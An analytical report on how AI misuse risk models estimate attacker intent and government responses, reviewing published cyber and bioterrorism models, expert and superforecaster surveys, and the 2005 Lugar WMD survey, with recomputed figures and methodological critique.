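# Choosing experts to estimate attacker intent and state behaviour in AI risk models

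## Questions about intent in a quantitative risk model

A quantitative risk model breaks a harmful event into steps, gives each step a number and combines the numbers into an estimate of the expected harm. Engineers developed the technique for nuclear power plants in the 1970s and later used it on rockets and the Space Shuttle. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence, particularly to attacks that people might carry out with an AI system's help, such as a ransomware campaign or an attempt to start an epidemic. Unlike a pump failure in a power plant, an attack happens only if somebody decides to carry it out, and its consequences depend partly on what governments then do. Modellers therefore need numbers for human choices, and the people who know most about those choices (terrorism researchers, intelligence analysts and scholars of international relations) seldom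 work on AI.

The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) defines risk by four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risk modelling into building scenarios, which trace the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. It uses the term "threat modelling" when those steps involve an adversary who intends harm.

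### The basic product

For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Each uncertain quantity in such a calculation is a node. The chance of success usually splits into many nodes, one for each step the attacker must complete, and experts estimate each one assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues treat the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI could raise the first by giving more people a reason to attack and the second by letting each attacker work faster.

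Many nodes are technical and concern skill, equipment and defences. An intent node is about whether, how often or against whom an attacker would choose to act. A state-response node is about what a government would do before, during or after an attack.

The natural source for any of these numbers is a base rate, meaning how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. For common crimes, this works even for intent. A count of last year's ransomware attacks already includes everyone who had a motive and acted on it, so an analyst doesn't need to ask why they did it. The method doesn't work for rare attacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied one formula (frequency × chance of success × harm) to cyberattacks and biological attacks. They argue that analysts can use breach reports and similar records to correct a wrong estimate about cyberattacks,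 although their own cyber figures are illustrative assumptions. For biological attacks, they found that nobody can observe any of the three terms, and they left frequency and harm without a value.

When there are too few records to estimate from, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. The most common form is the Delphi study, which runs in rounds. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, each expert first estimates alone. The group then discusses the answers and the reasons for them, each expert may revise, and the organisers combine the final figures. For every node, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

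The National Academies committee lists the intent of terrorist groups among the quantities that call for expert elicitation because good data or a clear consensus is lacking. It also advises analysts to ask experts only about factors of which they have relevant experience. Murray and colleagues instead keep one panel for all the nodes of a model, reasoning that estimating one node helps with the next. This is sensible when all the nodes are technical, but a specialist in network intrusion has no obvious advantage in estimating how many people would want to intrude. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) put such questions to nine cybersecurity experts. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied far more for numbers of actors, numbers of attempts and size of damage than for chances of success, partly because a probability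 cannot exceed 1 while a count has no upper limit.

### What "intent" covers

The descriptions of attackers that AI companies publish are of limited help with questions about intent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found attackers described mostly by skill and resources ("low to medium resourced actors"), occasionally by a bare label such as "terrorists", and in some policies not at all. Zhang's proposed profile has six attributes, including technical sophistication, money and time horizon, but none covers motive. One sample profile is a radicalised graduate researcher, whose ideological commitment appears in the prose description but not in the coded profile. Leaving out motive is reasonable when designing a test of what an AI system can do, because the tester assumes an attacker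 who wants to attack, but a risk modeller cannot make that assumption.

The attempt rate for a kind of attack is the share of people or groups able to mount it who would try it in a given year. Estimating it involves at least three questions: what share of those able to mount the attack wish to do mass harm, what share of those would choose this kind of weapon over guns, vehicles or explosives, and what share of those would act this year rather than talk about it or wait. Multiplying the answers gives the attempt rate. To use invented numbers, if 1 able person in 1,000 had the wish, 1 in 20 of those would choose the weapon, and 1 in 10 of those would act within the year, the rate would be 5 per million. A terrorism researcher may have good grounds for a view on the choice of weapon but very little to say about how common the wish is in the general population.

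The attackers' choice of target is also a matter of intent. It changes two factors in the product, the chance of success and the harm per success, but may not change the number of attempts.

Another question is whether easier means would change the attacker's choice. This is awkward to model because it ties intent nodes to technical ones. If AI makes an attack more likely to work, more people may think it worth trying, so two factors of the product rise together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture this link, though they expect it to exist. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does allow for it, by doubling the attempt rate among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology once AI can coach them. Attackers may also switch methods. One who switches from explosives to a cyberattack adds an attempt to one model and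 removes one from another, so total harm may rise much less than the cyber model alone would suggest, or may even fall.

Some risk analysts hold that nobody should assign probabilities to the choices of an intelligent adversary, meaning an attacker who observes the defences and changes plans in response.

### What governments would do

State-response questions arise both before and after an attack. Beforehand, a government may sponsor the attackers with money, materials or shelter, which raises the number of capable actors and their chance of success. Or it may deter them by threatening punishment, which lowers the attempt rate. Afterwards, officials have to attribute the attack, which means working out who did it and deciding whether to say so publicly. They then have to decide whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliation may escalate into a war that kills many more people than the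 attack did. These questions are linked, because a threat of punishment deters only those who expect to be identified.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) sets out a chain of this sort for how a smaller war could grow into a war between great powers. It multiplies four terms: the rate of smaller wars, the share in which great powers join on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of those in which attempts at de-escalation fail. The last three are state-response nodes, for which the paper gives no figures, only judgments about whether AI would raise or lower each one.

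The historical base rate for the chain is zero, because no Cold War proxy war ended in open war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded, and they doubt that the conditions behind it will last. Someone else could read it as evidence that leaders facing nuclear weapons reliably step back. The count fits both readings, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how particular crises went.

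The National Academies committee thinks it may be fair to assume some consistency in the behaviour of states and organised terrorist groups, which would make their behaviour easier to estimate. The assumption is less fair for lone attackers, who can be opportunistic or idiosyncratic in picking targets and methods. But regimes change, and the preferences that an analyst has spent years learning change with them.

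### How far an error travels

In an invented example, about 200,000 people are able to carry out a certain attack. The attempt rate is the 5 per million worked out above, each person who tries does so once, 2% of attempts succeed, and each successful attack kills 500 people.

200,000 × 0.000005 × 1 × 0.02 × 500 = 10 expected deaths a year

Suppose years of laboratory work narrow the chance of success to between 1.8% and 2.2%. The result then lies between 9 and 11 deaths. But if the attempt rate could be ten times too high or too low, the result lies between 1 and 100, and the laboratory's precision does almost nothing to narrow that range. Moderate errors can combine to produce a tenfold error. If each of the three shares behind the attempt rate is too low by a factor of just over two, the attempt rate is ten times too low.

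An error in the intent node cancels out when an analyst wants only the ratio between the risk with AI and the baseline (the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI), provided that AI does not change the attempt rate. In that case, if AI doubles the chance of success, the risk also doubles, whatever the attempt rate is. An analyst who compares the expected harm with a fixed limit, such as $1 billion of damage a year, needs the attempt rate itself.

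### Who observes what

Terrorism researchers study groups and plots through open sources. Zhang notes that physical attacks leave court records, surveillance footage, financial transactions and testimony that researchers can use to reconstruct the preparations. But in one American collection, only 272 of 1,360 cases had usable information about timing.

Intelligence analysts read secret reporting on active groups and governments, sometimes including what their members tell one another. But analysts may not understand the technical limits an adversary faces. The National Academies committee also warns against deferring to experts because they are senior or have access to classified material.

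Scholars of international relations study what governments did in past crises, wars and negotiations and, once archives open, some of what leaders said in private at the time. Criminal investigators question suspects and witnesses and search their devices. They probably come closest to learning an individual's motives, but only for people who came to the attention of the police.

Threat analysts at AI companies see accounts and requests, so they learn what people try to make an AI system do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, but that systematic data on the prevalence of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are still limited. A company's analysts also cannot observe anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

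Generalist forecasters observe none of this first-hand and work from what others publish. Their qualification is a record of past predictions with known results. A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability that a certain group will attempt a chemical attack within a year. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the group makes no attempt that year and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

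That average reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. If one group in ten attempts an attack each year, a forecaster who says 10% for every group is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for picking out the dangerous one. Calibration matters most for estimating the attempt rate of a large population, whereas an agency deciding which group to watch needs discrimination.

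Calibration also applies to ranges, and experts in an elicitation mostly give ranges. People who are 98% sure of their ranges should miss the true value 2% of the time. The National Academies committee describes an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in which participants missed 41% of the time, and still missed 23% of the time after a round of feedback.

The method is also harder to apply to rare events. If an attack has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 each year, and one forecaster says 0.1% every year while another says 1%, their answers differ tenfold in a risk model. But there is a roughly 90% chance that the attack never happens over a century. Their Brier scores would then be 0.000001 and 0.0001, and no one would take that difference as proof that either is the better judge. The committee has the same worry about nuclear events, which have been too few to show who forecasts them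 well. Any test of judgment about such attacks has to rely on more common events and on the few old forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

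## Who estimated intent in published models of AI-enabled attacks

Most of the people who estimated intent for published models of AI-enabled attacks were specialists in the attack technology, generalist forecasters or the modellers themselves. Judging by the published descriptions of them, few study attackers.

### Cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues built nine cyber models in a project led from the research organisation SaferAI, and four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios. The team took the baseline values, including how many groups mount each kind of attack today, from threat-intelligence data and past cases, and one specialist per model checked them. A panel of nine experts then estimated uplift, the change AI makes to an attacker's ability or to the risk, for only one of the models. For the other eight, the team used simulated experts, which are language models instructed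 to answer as experts would, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In those eight models, no human panel estimated how many more people would attack once AI could help them.

In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues justify using simulated experts because few people know both AI and a given field of risk, but only on the condition that the simulated answers are compared with human ones. In that comparison, the simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the panel's. Agreement was worse for quantities such as the number of actors, where the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift than the humans did. For total risk, the gap widened as the AI system under consideration became more capable. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges.

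Nobody knows the true number of future attackers, so the human experts may have been wrong rather than the simulated ones. Simulated experts agreed well with humans on whether an attacker completes a technical step, but that is no reason to trust them on how many people will attack. Their narrow ranges are also a bad sign, because human experts disagree most about the number of attackers. Members of the human panel differed greatly in confidence, and their estimates spread further apart as they considered more capable AI.

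The intent estimates affect the results. Murray and colleagues found that AI available at the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that no single factor accounted for most of the increase across them. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but the estimates can be corrected later, since a forecast that damage will rise tenfold can be compared with losses in the following years. They note that for biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks only sets an upper limit on the risk.

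In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose modelling phishing with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. They call for analysis of the threat landscape, but the evidence they describe for these quantities consists largely of benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and other tests of AI systems. Such tests measure what an attacker could do with a system but not how many people would use it that way.

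Company threat analysts sometimes have counts of the attempts made by one actor, which are the data needed for an intent node. Jackson and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's analysts in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. This is a single striking case, and the typical attacker may make far fewer attempts.

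### Biologists and superforecasters on epidemics

For biological attacks, the largest panel consisted mainly of biologists and biosecurity specialists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if an AI system had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters' results were similar.

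The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, recruited experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering-biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. It classified them by expertise in biosecurity (24%), laboratory biology (17%) or both (59%), with no category for people who study terrorists or governments. Of the experts, 46% had studied a branch of biology and 26% had studied medicine. About 13 people came from other fields, including any political scientists. Some of the biosecurity specialists may well know a great deal about attackers, but the classification doesn't show how many.

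A forecast of all human-caused epidemics is of little use for estimating intent, because it covers every possible culprit and also depends on the obstacles they would face. The survey also included a direct question about intent, which Righetti reports. Respondents estimated what share of people at two levels of training would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to make a biological weapon capable of starting an epidemic, with the intention of killing more than 10,000 people. The central estimate was about 1 in 100,000 for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and 1 in 10 million for people with less training.

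The answers for the doctorate holders ranged from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million. Two respondents' answers implied a rate of 1 in 1,000. By Righetti's count, about 150,000 people worldwide have such a doctorate and enough money for the equipment, so 1 in 1,000 would mean 150 of them working on an epidemic weapon every year. Righetti found such figures absurd and suspected that some respondents had misread the question. Alternatively, people who rarely work with very small probabilities may find it hard to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1 million.

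The survey also shows why modellers should be careful with "what if" forecasts. The Institute and a partner organisation tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched the virologists, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. So the condition attached to the 1.5% forecast had already been met. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two samples differed, so this doesn't show that any individual forecaster was inconsistent. But a modeller who had taken the 1.5% at face value would have expected a higher figure in the later survey.

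Parry and colleagues also compared their forecasters' predictions with the results of a real trial. The non-profit Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and some with AI models from the summer of 2025 as well. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median virologist had predicted 30% without AI and 40% with it, while the median superforecaster had predicted 8% and 16%. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell in between. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

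This tested judgment about skill, so it doesn't show that superforecasters understand attackers better. It does show that a specialist's knowledge of a laboratory may not carry over to forecasting how well novices will do there, let alone how many of them would want to cause an epidemic. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median outbreak forecast only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, although the typical forecaster had overestimated how well the AI-assisted group would do by about fivefold. Most respondents evidently thought the risk depended heavily on other things, including accidents, which the definition of "human-caused" covered.

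### How Righetti set the attempt rate

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, modelled the narrower danger of one person, or a very small group, engineering a virus to start an epidemic. The model covers people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else with the necessary money. It counts at least a month of serious effort in a given year as an attempt. Righetti personally chose the attempt rates after weighing four kinds of evidence.

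| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past pursuit of biological agents | about 0.01 |
| Plots to kill US presidents | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| Ideologies that could justify an epidemic | 0.00002 to 0.01, as a lower bound |
| Survey answers | about 10 (doctorates) and 0.1 (less training), as an upper bound |
| Rates used in the model | 0.3 (doctorates), 0.03 (science graduates), 0.01 (others) |

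Righetti started from a database of past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It lists 13 individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. About half of those with a known education had a degree. Six or seven people out of some 21 million graduates over 30 years is a rate of roughly 1 in 100 million per year.

A colleague, Rose Hadshar, reviewed a separate set of cases to judge who would have tried to start an epidemic if they had had the biological capability. She estimated about 2.5 cases since 1970, or 1 in 450 million per year. The clearest was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, and the doubtful ones included al-Qaeda and Islamic State. All of these are organisations, whereas the model covers people acting alone, whose motives may differ.

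The comparison with assassinations is a guess that attempts to start an epidemic are about as common as plots against American presidents. The appendix counts 32 known plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults, or about 1 plot per 400 million people per year. The main text gives 32 per 400 million, which is about thirty times too high. This error may have affected the result, because the rate Righetti uses for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is the geometric mean of 0.01 (from past cases) and the mistaken 0.1.

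Righetti based the estimate from beliefs on apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist ideas. Righetti used the size of online communities to guess that 450,000 Americans hold some version of these ideas, then guessed how many hold a violent version, how many of those act on it in a year, and how many of those would choose an epidemic. The guesses for the violent share and the rate of acting on it draw on figures for jihadists and the far right in the United States and for environmental protesters in Britain. The share who would choose an epidemic, 10% to 50%, is Righetti's own guess. The median result is one attempt per decade in the whole adult population. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because some attackers have no ideology or make one up afterwards.

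At the end of the appendix, Righetti averages the estimates from incidents and beliefs to get 1 in 1 billion per year, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. The model's rate for science graduates is thirty times higher. Applied to all 20 million graduates, it implies that somebody starts a serious attempt about every 20 months, whereas Righetti counts about two comparable cases in 30 years. Secret or abandoned plots could account for part of the gap. Some experts Righetti interviewed believed that the true number of Americans intending to use ricin, a poison, was more than thirty times the public count.

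The model's chance of laboratory success also depends on a judgment about motivation, because somebody willing to work for a year is more likely to succeed than somebody who gives up after a month. Righetti estimated that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, which leaves 8% of those who put in one month still working after twelve. The evidence included past terrorist plots, the survey and, as a rough check, studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. A virologist asked for the chance of laboratory success is therefore partly estimating determination, which a terrorism researcher may be better able to judge.

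### Reworking the totals

Readers can check Righetti's summary table by hand. For each group, the number of people able to carry out an attack is the group's size times the share who could succeed in a laboratory times the share who would overcome the practical obstacles outside it. For the doctorate holders, that is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67, or about 20,000. Multiplying this number by the attempt rate gives the expected number of attempts per year.

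| Group | Able today | Attempts per year today | Able with AI | Attempts per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 20,100 | 0.0060 | 40,200 | 0.0121 |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 0.0020 | 726,000 | 0.0436 |
| Others | 66,000 | 0.0007 | 660,000 | 0.0132 |
| All | 152,100 | 0.0087 | 1,426,200 | 0.0688 |

Righetti gives each attempt by an able person a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths. Today's yearly risk is then 0.0087 × 0.2, or 0.17%, while Righetti reports 0.15%. The difference is due to rounding, as the body of the report has slightly lower success rates than the summary table, and these give 0.15%.

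One row of the summary table is mislabelled. The label describes the 67% for doctorate holders and 33% for everyone else as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". In the body of the report, these are success rates, and Righetti argues that trained biologists would have an easier time because their purchases look legitimate. Using the figures as labelled would give the same 0.17% for today but 2.4% in the AI scenario, more than twice the reported figure.

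About 70% of today's expected attempts come from the doctorate holders, although they make up only 13% of those able to attack. The baseline therefore depends mostly on their attempt rate of 0.3 per million. Only the survey, which Righetti gave less weight, concerns them in particular; the evidence from past cases, assassinations and beliefs does not. The tenfold gap between their attempt rate and that of the science graduates otherwise rests on the arguments that a biologist is more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, and that the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. If the doctorate holders had the same attempt rate as the graduates, the yearly risk would fall from 0.17% to 0.065%.

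Using the survey's central answers for the two groups would have changed the model's result far more, raising it to about 4% per year, some 24 times the result above. That is also more than ten times the survey's median for human-caused epidemics of every origin, although that question set a higher threshold for deaths. This supports Righetti's decision to discount the respondents' answers on intent, which are hard to reconcile with their answers on total risk.

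In the AI scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning. Righetti doubles the attempt rate for everyone without the doctorate. The rounded figures give a risk of 1.4% per year, compared with the reported 1.05%. Most of the increase comes from more people being able to do the laboratory work, which alone would raise the risk from 0.17% to 0.81%. The higher attempt rates account for the rest, though alone they would raise the risk only to 0.23%.

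In this scenario, doctorate holders' share of attempts drops to less than a fifth, so the important unknown becomes the attempt rate among people with less training. The appendix and the model differ thirtyfold on this rate. If everyone without the doctorate started at the appendix's rate of 1 in 1 billion and AI doubled it, the risk with AI would be 0.3% per year instead of 1.4%.

### The eleven reviewers

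Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model and supply their own numbers. Of these reviewers, Gary Ackerman has the career most clearly centred on attackers. He founded the unconventional-weapons division of START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Kathleen Vogel, a professor with a chemistry doctorate, has written on whether the biological threat is exaggerated. The other experts were Sarah Carter, a science-policy consultant; Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist who runs a homeland-security consultancy; Forest Crawford, a statistician at the research organisation RAND; and Jon Laurent, a molecular biologist who builds AI systems for science. Righetti recruited the experts by convenience but looked for differing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had answered its survey well.

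Each reviewer was asked to spend about five hours on the task and could revise after seeing the others' answers. Their medians, 0.1% per year today and 0.6% in the AI scenario, were close to Righetti's. But they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before giving their numbers, which Righetti acknowledges may have anchored them. The survey's respondents, who had seen no such draft, gave central attempt rates 3 to 33 times higher than the model's. The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is therefore weak evidence that the attempt rates are right.

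The superforecasters' median range for science graduates was about three times higher than Righetti's. This gap was small compared with the differences within each group. For several parameters, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's.

In their comments, the estimators disagreed about whether people with technical degrees are less likely to become radical. One thought they are, because they tend to be better off and less drawn to religious extremism. Three others argued along similar lines, and two argued the opposite. One estimator suggested that cuts to American science funding could push scientists towards violence, and another that the experience of Covid would put people off biological weapons. Terrorism researchers could check the claim about degrees against the backgrounds of known attackers. The remarks about funding and Covid are guesses about current mood, and a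 specialist might not guess much better.

### Attempts and the chance of success

All of these figures depend on how strongly intent responds to ability. If it responds strongly, a model with a fixed attempt rate will miss much of AI's effect. Murray and colleagues let AI raise the number of attackers in their cyber models, but they estimate that rise separately from the chance of success. Righetti's doubling is a guess at how strongly intent responds, and other guesses give very different results.

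| Attempt rates in the AI scenario | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.81% |
| Doubled for everyone without the doctorate (Righetti) | 1.4% |
| Raised in proportion to laboratory success, for all groups | 6.6% |

Righetti's reasoning could support more than a doubling of the science graduates' attempt rate. Righetti gives doctorate holders a higher attempt rate partly because they are more likely to succeed. In the AI scenario, 11% of science graduates could succeed in the laboratory, more than half of today's 20% for doctorate holders. If the chance of success explained the whole tenfold gap in attempt rates, the graduates' rate should rise most of the way to the doctorate holders' 0.3 per million, but Righetti raises it only to 0.06. At 0.3, the yearly risk would be 4.9%. This is best read as an upper figure, because awareness probably explains some of the gap too.

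The forecasters in the later survey did not seem to expect outbreak risk to rise steeply as more novices succeeded. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with various results. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie almost on a straight line. If attempts by novices rose in proportion to their chance of success, the risk from novices would grow with the square of that chance, and the first two answers would imply about 1.95% for the third. Either the respondents thought that easier attacks would tempt few more people to try, or they didn't consider this effect. Most were biologists, biosecurity experts or generalists, so their answers are poor evidence of how attackers would behave.

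Past behaviour gives mixed evidence on whether AI's help would lead more people to attempt biological attacks. Righetti cites research which found that lone actors usually choose simple plots and that terrorists often pay little attention to strategy. Bombs and guns remain easier than a virus even with AI's help, and Covid does not appear to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. But many who study the subject say that difficulty is the reason no terrorist has successfully used an infectious pathogen. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but later carried it out. The reviewers also disagreed. One expected attempts to rise in every group, most of all among science graduates, while another considered raising the rate but decided that it would be too speculative.

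A would-be attacker also has to decide whether to try without knowing the true chance of success. The virologists in the later survey expected 40% of AI-assisted novices to complete the tasks, about eight times the actual share, and an amateur could misjudge the odds as badly. AI could then increase the number of attempts well before it increased the number of successes. During that period, the attempt rate would depend on what people believe about AI, which neither benchmarks nor laboratory trials measure.

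## Surveys of weapons experts compared with what happened

Several forecasts of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks covered periods that have now ended. They came from people a modeller might well consult today, including former officials, arms-control specialists and biologists.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and non-proliferation, the effort to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He published the 85 replies in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued, from the political right and left, including several dozen from abroad. He left out serving members of the administration. His list of their fields includes diplomacy, military affairs, arms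 inspection and intelligence, but not terrorism research, although most of the questions about attacks concerned terrorists.

| Attack somewhere in the world | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
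| "Dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Respondents disagreed far more than the averages suggest, with ten-year answers ranging from 0% to 100% for every kind of attack. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalysed the survey at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They reconstructed 651 answers from the published charts and estimated that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast together explained only 8% of the variation. The rest came from differences between respondents, or from noise in their answers. A modeller could therefore change the result more by choosing a different panel than by asking about nuclear instead of chemical weapons.

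About 12% of answers fall between 50% and 59%, compared with 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. Booker and colleagues suspect that most of these were exactly 50%, which may have meant "I don't know". Counting such answers as real estimates pulls the average upwards.

Lugar let people skip questions, but hardly anyone did, except when asked to look twenty years ahead. Booker and colleagues conclude that many of the answers were outside the respondent's field, since no participant could have been an expert in every topic, from dirty bombs to disease. They recommend sending each expert only the questions relevant to their field and asking for a range and for reasons. Lugar's office did none of these things.

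### The 50% and 70% figures

Lugar warned that nobody could find the risk of at least one attack by compounding the medians or averages, because the four risks are not independent. He then wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He did not explain these figures, and Booker and colleagues found no combination of medians or averages that would produce them. Yet treating the medians as independent comes very close:

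five years: 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%

ten years: 1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 67%

The ten-year figure is probably even closer. Booker and colleagues found that only 35 of 80 respondents put the ten-year chemical risk below 20%, so the median can't have been 15%, as printed. With a median of 20%, the combined risk is 69%. Lugar's office may have done the calculation he warned against and rounded the results up. His "as high as" would still be defensible, because the combined risk is lower if the individual risks rise and fall together. At the extreme, it would be no higher than the largest single risk, which was 25% over five years and 40% over ten.

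Lugar also cautioned that this was not a scientific poll, but his press release, reproduced in beSpacific's *Lugar Releases New Report on WMD Threats and Responses* (2005), said that "the world faces a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack". According to the list of citing documents published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), a news story by the Norwegian foundation Bellona reported the 70% for all four weapons as a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism.

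Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey. Of these, 14 criticised it, 15 raised doubts but used the numbers anyway, and 90 raised no doubts. Of the 94 that quoted specific results, 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. A former aide to Lugar told them the write-up had stressed the percentages because these would attract the press, although the organisers considered the written answers more informative.

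### What the absence of attacks proves

Booker and colleagues state that none of the attacks had occurred by the time they wrote. If the four ten-year averages are treated as independent, the chance of that outcome for the first decade was

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 = 0.20

An outcome with a 20% chance is not very surprising. But a cautious respondent who gave each attack a 5% chance would have put the chance of no attacks at 81%, about four times higher. Anyone who found the cautious respondent and the average equally believable in 2005 should therefore have favoured the cautious one by about four to one in 2015. The evidence is weaker if the risks were strongly linked. The chance of a decade without any attack, based on the averages, could then have been as high as 60%, and at that level the ratio would drop to 1.6 to one.

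The outcome is strong evidence only against the forecasts of the most confident respondents. Four people had said a nuclear attack within ten years was certain, and three had said the same of a major chemical attack. Someone who gave each of the four types of attack a 50% chance would have given a decade with none of them only a 6% chance.

Each additional year without an attack is only weak evidence against the survey's estimates. If nuclear attacks occurred at the survey's average rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 87 years. Booker and colleagues started from the full spread of answers and used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to account for a decade without a nuclear attack. This lowered the average only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

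Elsewhere they judge the respondents more harshly than this evidence justifies. They calculated the chance of no attack from the average answers, using the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. They covered three successive periods for the five-year questions and one period for the ten-year questions. Three of their eight results appear to be mistakes.

| Question | Chance of no attack, as printed | Same formula, recomputed | Directly from the average answer |
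|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, three 5-year periods | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Biological, three 5-year periods | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Chemical, three 5-year periods | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Radiological, three 5-year periods | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Nuclear, one 10-year period | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Biological, one 10-year period | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Chemical, one 10-year period | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
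| Radiological, one 10-year period | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The last column differs because the Poisson formula needs the expected number of attacks, whereas the respondents gave the probability of at least one. A 39.8% chance of at least one attack means an expected 0.51 attacks, but Booker and colleagues entered 0.398. Some percentages in the same table also don't match their counts. For example, it lists 47 of 83 respondents as 44%, but the correct figure is 57%.

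Their interpretation is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. They conclude that the forecasts were no better than flipping a coin because the five-year averages gave roughly a 50% chance of no attack. But that figure measures how surprising the outcome was, and outcomes with a 50% chance happen often even when forecasts are accurate. They also count only respondents who answered 0% as correct, although an answer of 10% implies a 90% chance of no attack. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the four ten-year averages score 0.11. That is better than answering 50% throughout, which scores 0.25, but worse than simply assuming such attacks would stay rare and answering 5%, which scores 0.0025.

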